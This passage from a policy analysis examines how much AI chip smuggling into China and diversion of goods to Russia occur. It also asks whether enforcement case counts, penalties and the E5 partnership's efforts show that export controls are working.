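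The detection rate matters even more. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET compared smuggling to an iceberg in his interview with Tavenner. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 200,000 when half of the trade is hidden and 1 million when 90 percent is hidden.

Earlier estimates were far lower. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predates the group's statistical model, mentions tens of thousands of smuggled processors. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The estimates therefore rose partly because smuggling grew and partly because investigators found more of it.

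Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that smuggling increased by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, although the ranges overlap. Enforcement may have been failing, but demand for smuggled chips also rose. From April to July 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and buyers turned to smugglers. The estimated total of 663,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power, and even the low end of the range is too large for enforcement to have stopped the trade.

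### Why case counts and penalties mislead

Governments often measure enforcement by what they spend and whom they punish. BIS has more funded positions than a decade ago, though it now faces a proposed budget cut. American penalties have risen, and CSIS reported in September 2026 that bills in Congress could raise fines further.

The five governments publish no joint figures on staff, budgets, cases or penalties, and national figures are hard to compare. BIS can fine companies itself, but most of its partners' licensing offices cannot, so a low number of fines in Canada or New Zealand may reflect limited legal powers as much as limited enforcement effort.

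Penalty totals can also mislead within one country. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. That case could make up most of a year's total, but it concerned a manufacturer's own sales to a listed customer, so it is weak evidence about resale through transit countries.

More cases can mean better policing or more smuggling, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Smuggling schemes | Share detected | Cases |
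|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Better detection | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| More smuggling | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Better detection that deters smugglers | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The number of cases doubles in the second and third rows for opposite reasons. In the last row, enforcement has halved smuggling but the number of cases is unchanged, so a legislator who looked only at prosecutions would see no progress.

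Random inspections would help investigators estimate the share of buyers who have diverted chips, including those nobody suspected. Investigators could also record how long each scheme ran before they found it. Black-market prices provide some evidence too. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A rising mark-up might mean that smuggling had become riskier, or that Chinese developers wanted more chips.

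### What the partnerships can take credit for

Controls, company withdrawals, sanctions on banks and joint enforcement all affected Russia's imports within two years. Risinger and colleagues do not say which of these caused the changes they describe.

Joint enforcement cannot have been the main cause of the first collapse. The EU's direct exports fell in 2022, before the allies first published the shared list in May 2023 and the E5 began that June. The partnership between BIS and Canada's border agency started in June 2022, but it was far too small to explain a fall across Europe.

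Many companies also left Russia voluntarily. Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports fell most for brands whose owners announced a full withdrawal and least for those whose owners were stalling. But intermediaries replaced part of the trade. Neutral traders' share of sales rose by 44 percentage points for the withdrawing brands and by 21 points for the stalling ones. Companies that left therefore reduced supply even without inspections, though by less than their direct sales fell.

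The clearest single example involves the threat to banks. India's recorded sales of tier 3.A electronics to Russia averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023 and reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banking association in July about financing such trade, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues see the fall as a sign of how powerful the threat of American sanctions was, although they think Russia and India's efforts to balance their trade played a smaller part.

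EconPol (2024) likewise attributed a fall in Russian imports partly to payment difficulties that American executive orders had made worse. Price data support this less clearly, since the premium Russia paid China did not jump after the December 2023 order that threatened foreign banks. But a bank that refuses a payment may stop that sale without changing the price of sales that go ahead. Either way, the pressure came from the US Treasury and did not depend on the E5.

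Scheckenhofer and colleagues provide the best statistical hint that enforcement cooperation reduced diversion. They compared 2022 with 2023, when governments stepped up their efforts against evasion, and found that the extra likelihood of Russia-friendly countries exporting military goods to Russia fell from 22 to 18 percentage points. That drop is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Western countries also became more likely to sell these goods to the Russia-friendly group in 2023, which is evidence against such a reduction.

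Their figures for declared re-exports changed much more. The extra likelihood fell from 13.5 points to 1.7 for military goods and hardly changed for other goods, as one would expect if officials had concentrated on the shared list. But the data cover only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, and traders may have stopped declaring the goods as re-exports. American and European officials were also pressing these governments separately, so any success would be only partly due to the E5.

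The E5's own claim, that exchanging information helped its members seize goods bound for Russia's military, is narrower and more believable. A seizure stops one shipment, and critics who point to Western chips in new missiles have shown only that enforcement is incomplete. But the members published no figures, and a buyer who loses one shipment can often order another. The seizures support the first three premises in some cases but provide little evidence about the fourth.

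The E5 can be credited with even less on AI chips, about which it has published nothing. Malaysia's seizures and Singapore's charges show that transit countries can act, but both governments used their own laws. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may reduce smuggling, and figures for 2026 could begin to test that.

Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner try to measure enforcement more directly in *Escaping Protectionism*. Their model uses Russian customs records to compare actual enforcement with two hypothetical cases, one with no re-exporting and one where nothing restrains evasion. This could show how much all types of enforcement achieve together, but isolating the effect of the partnerships would require comparing places or companies they reached with similar ones they did not.

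One such comparison could use the letters in which BIS warned American companies about foreign parties suspected of supplying Russia. Researchers with access to the names could track those parties' shipments before and after the letters and compare them with shipments by similar traders that BIS had not named. They would also have to check whether new companies at the same addresses took over the business. To test whether telling allies makes a difference, BIS could share a randomly chosen half of a future list with its E5 partners immediately and the other half a few months later. The delay would let some shipments through, so BIS would have to leave the most dangerous suspects out of the test and share their names immediately.
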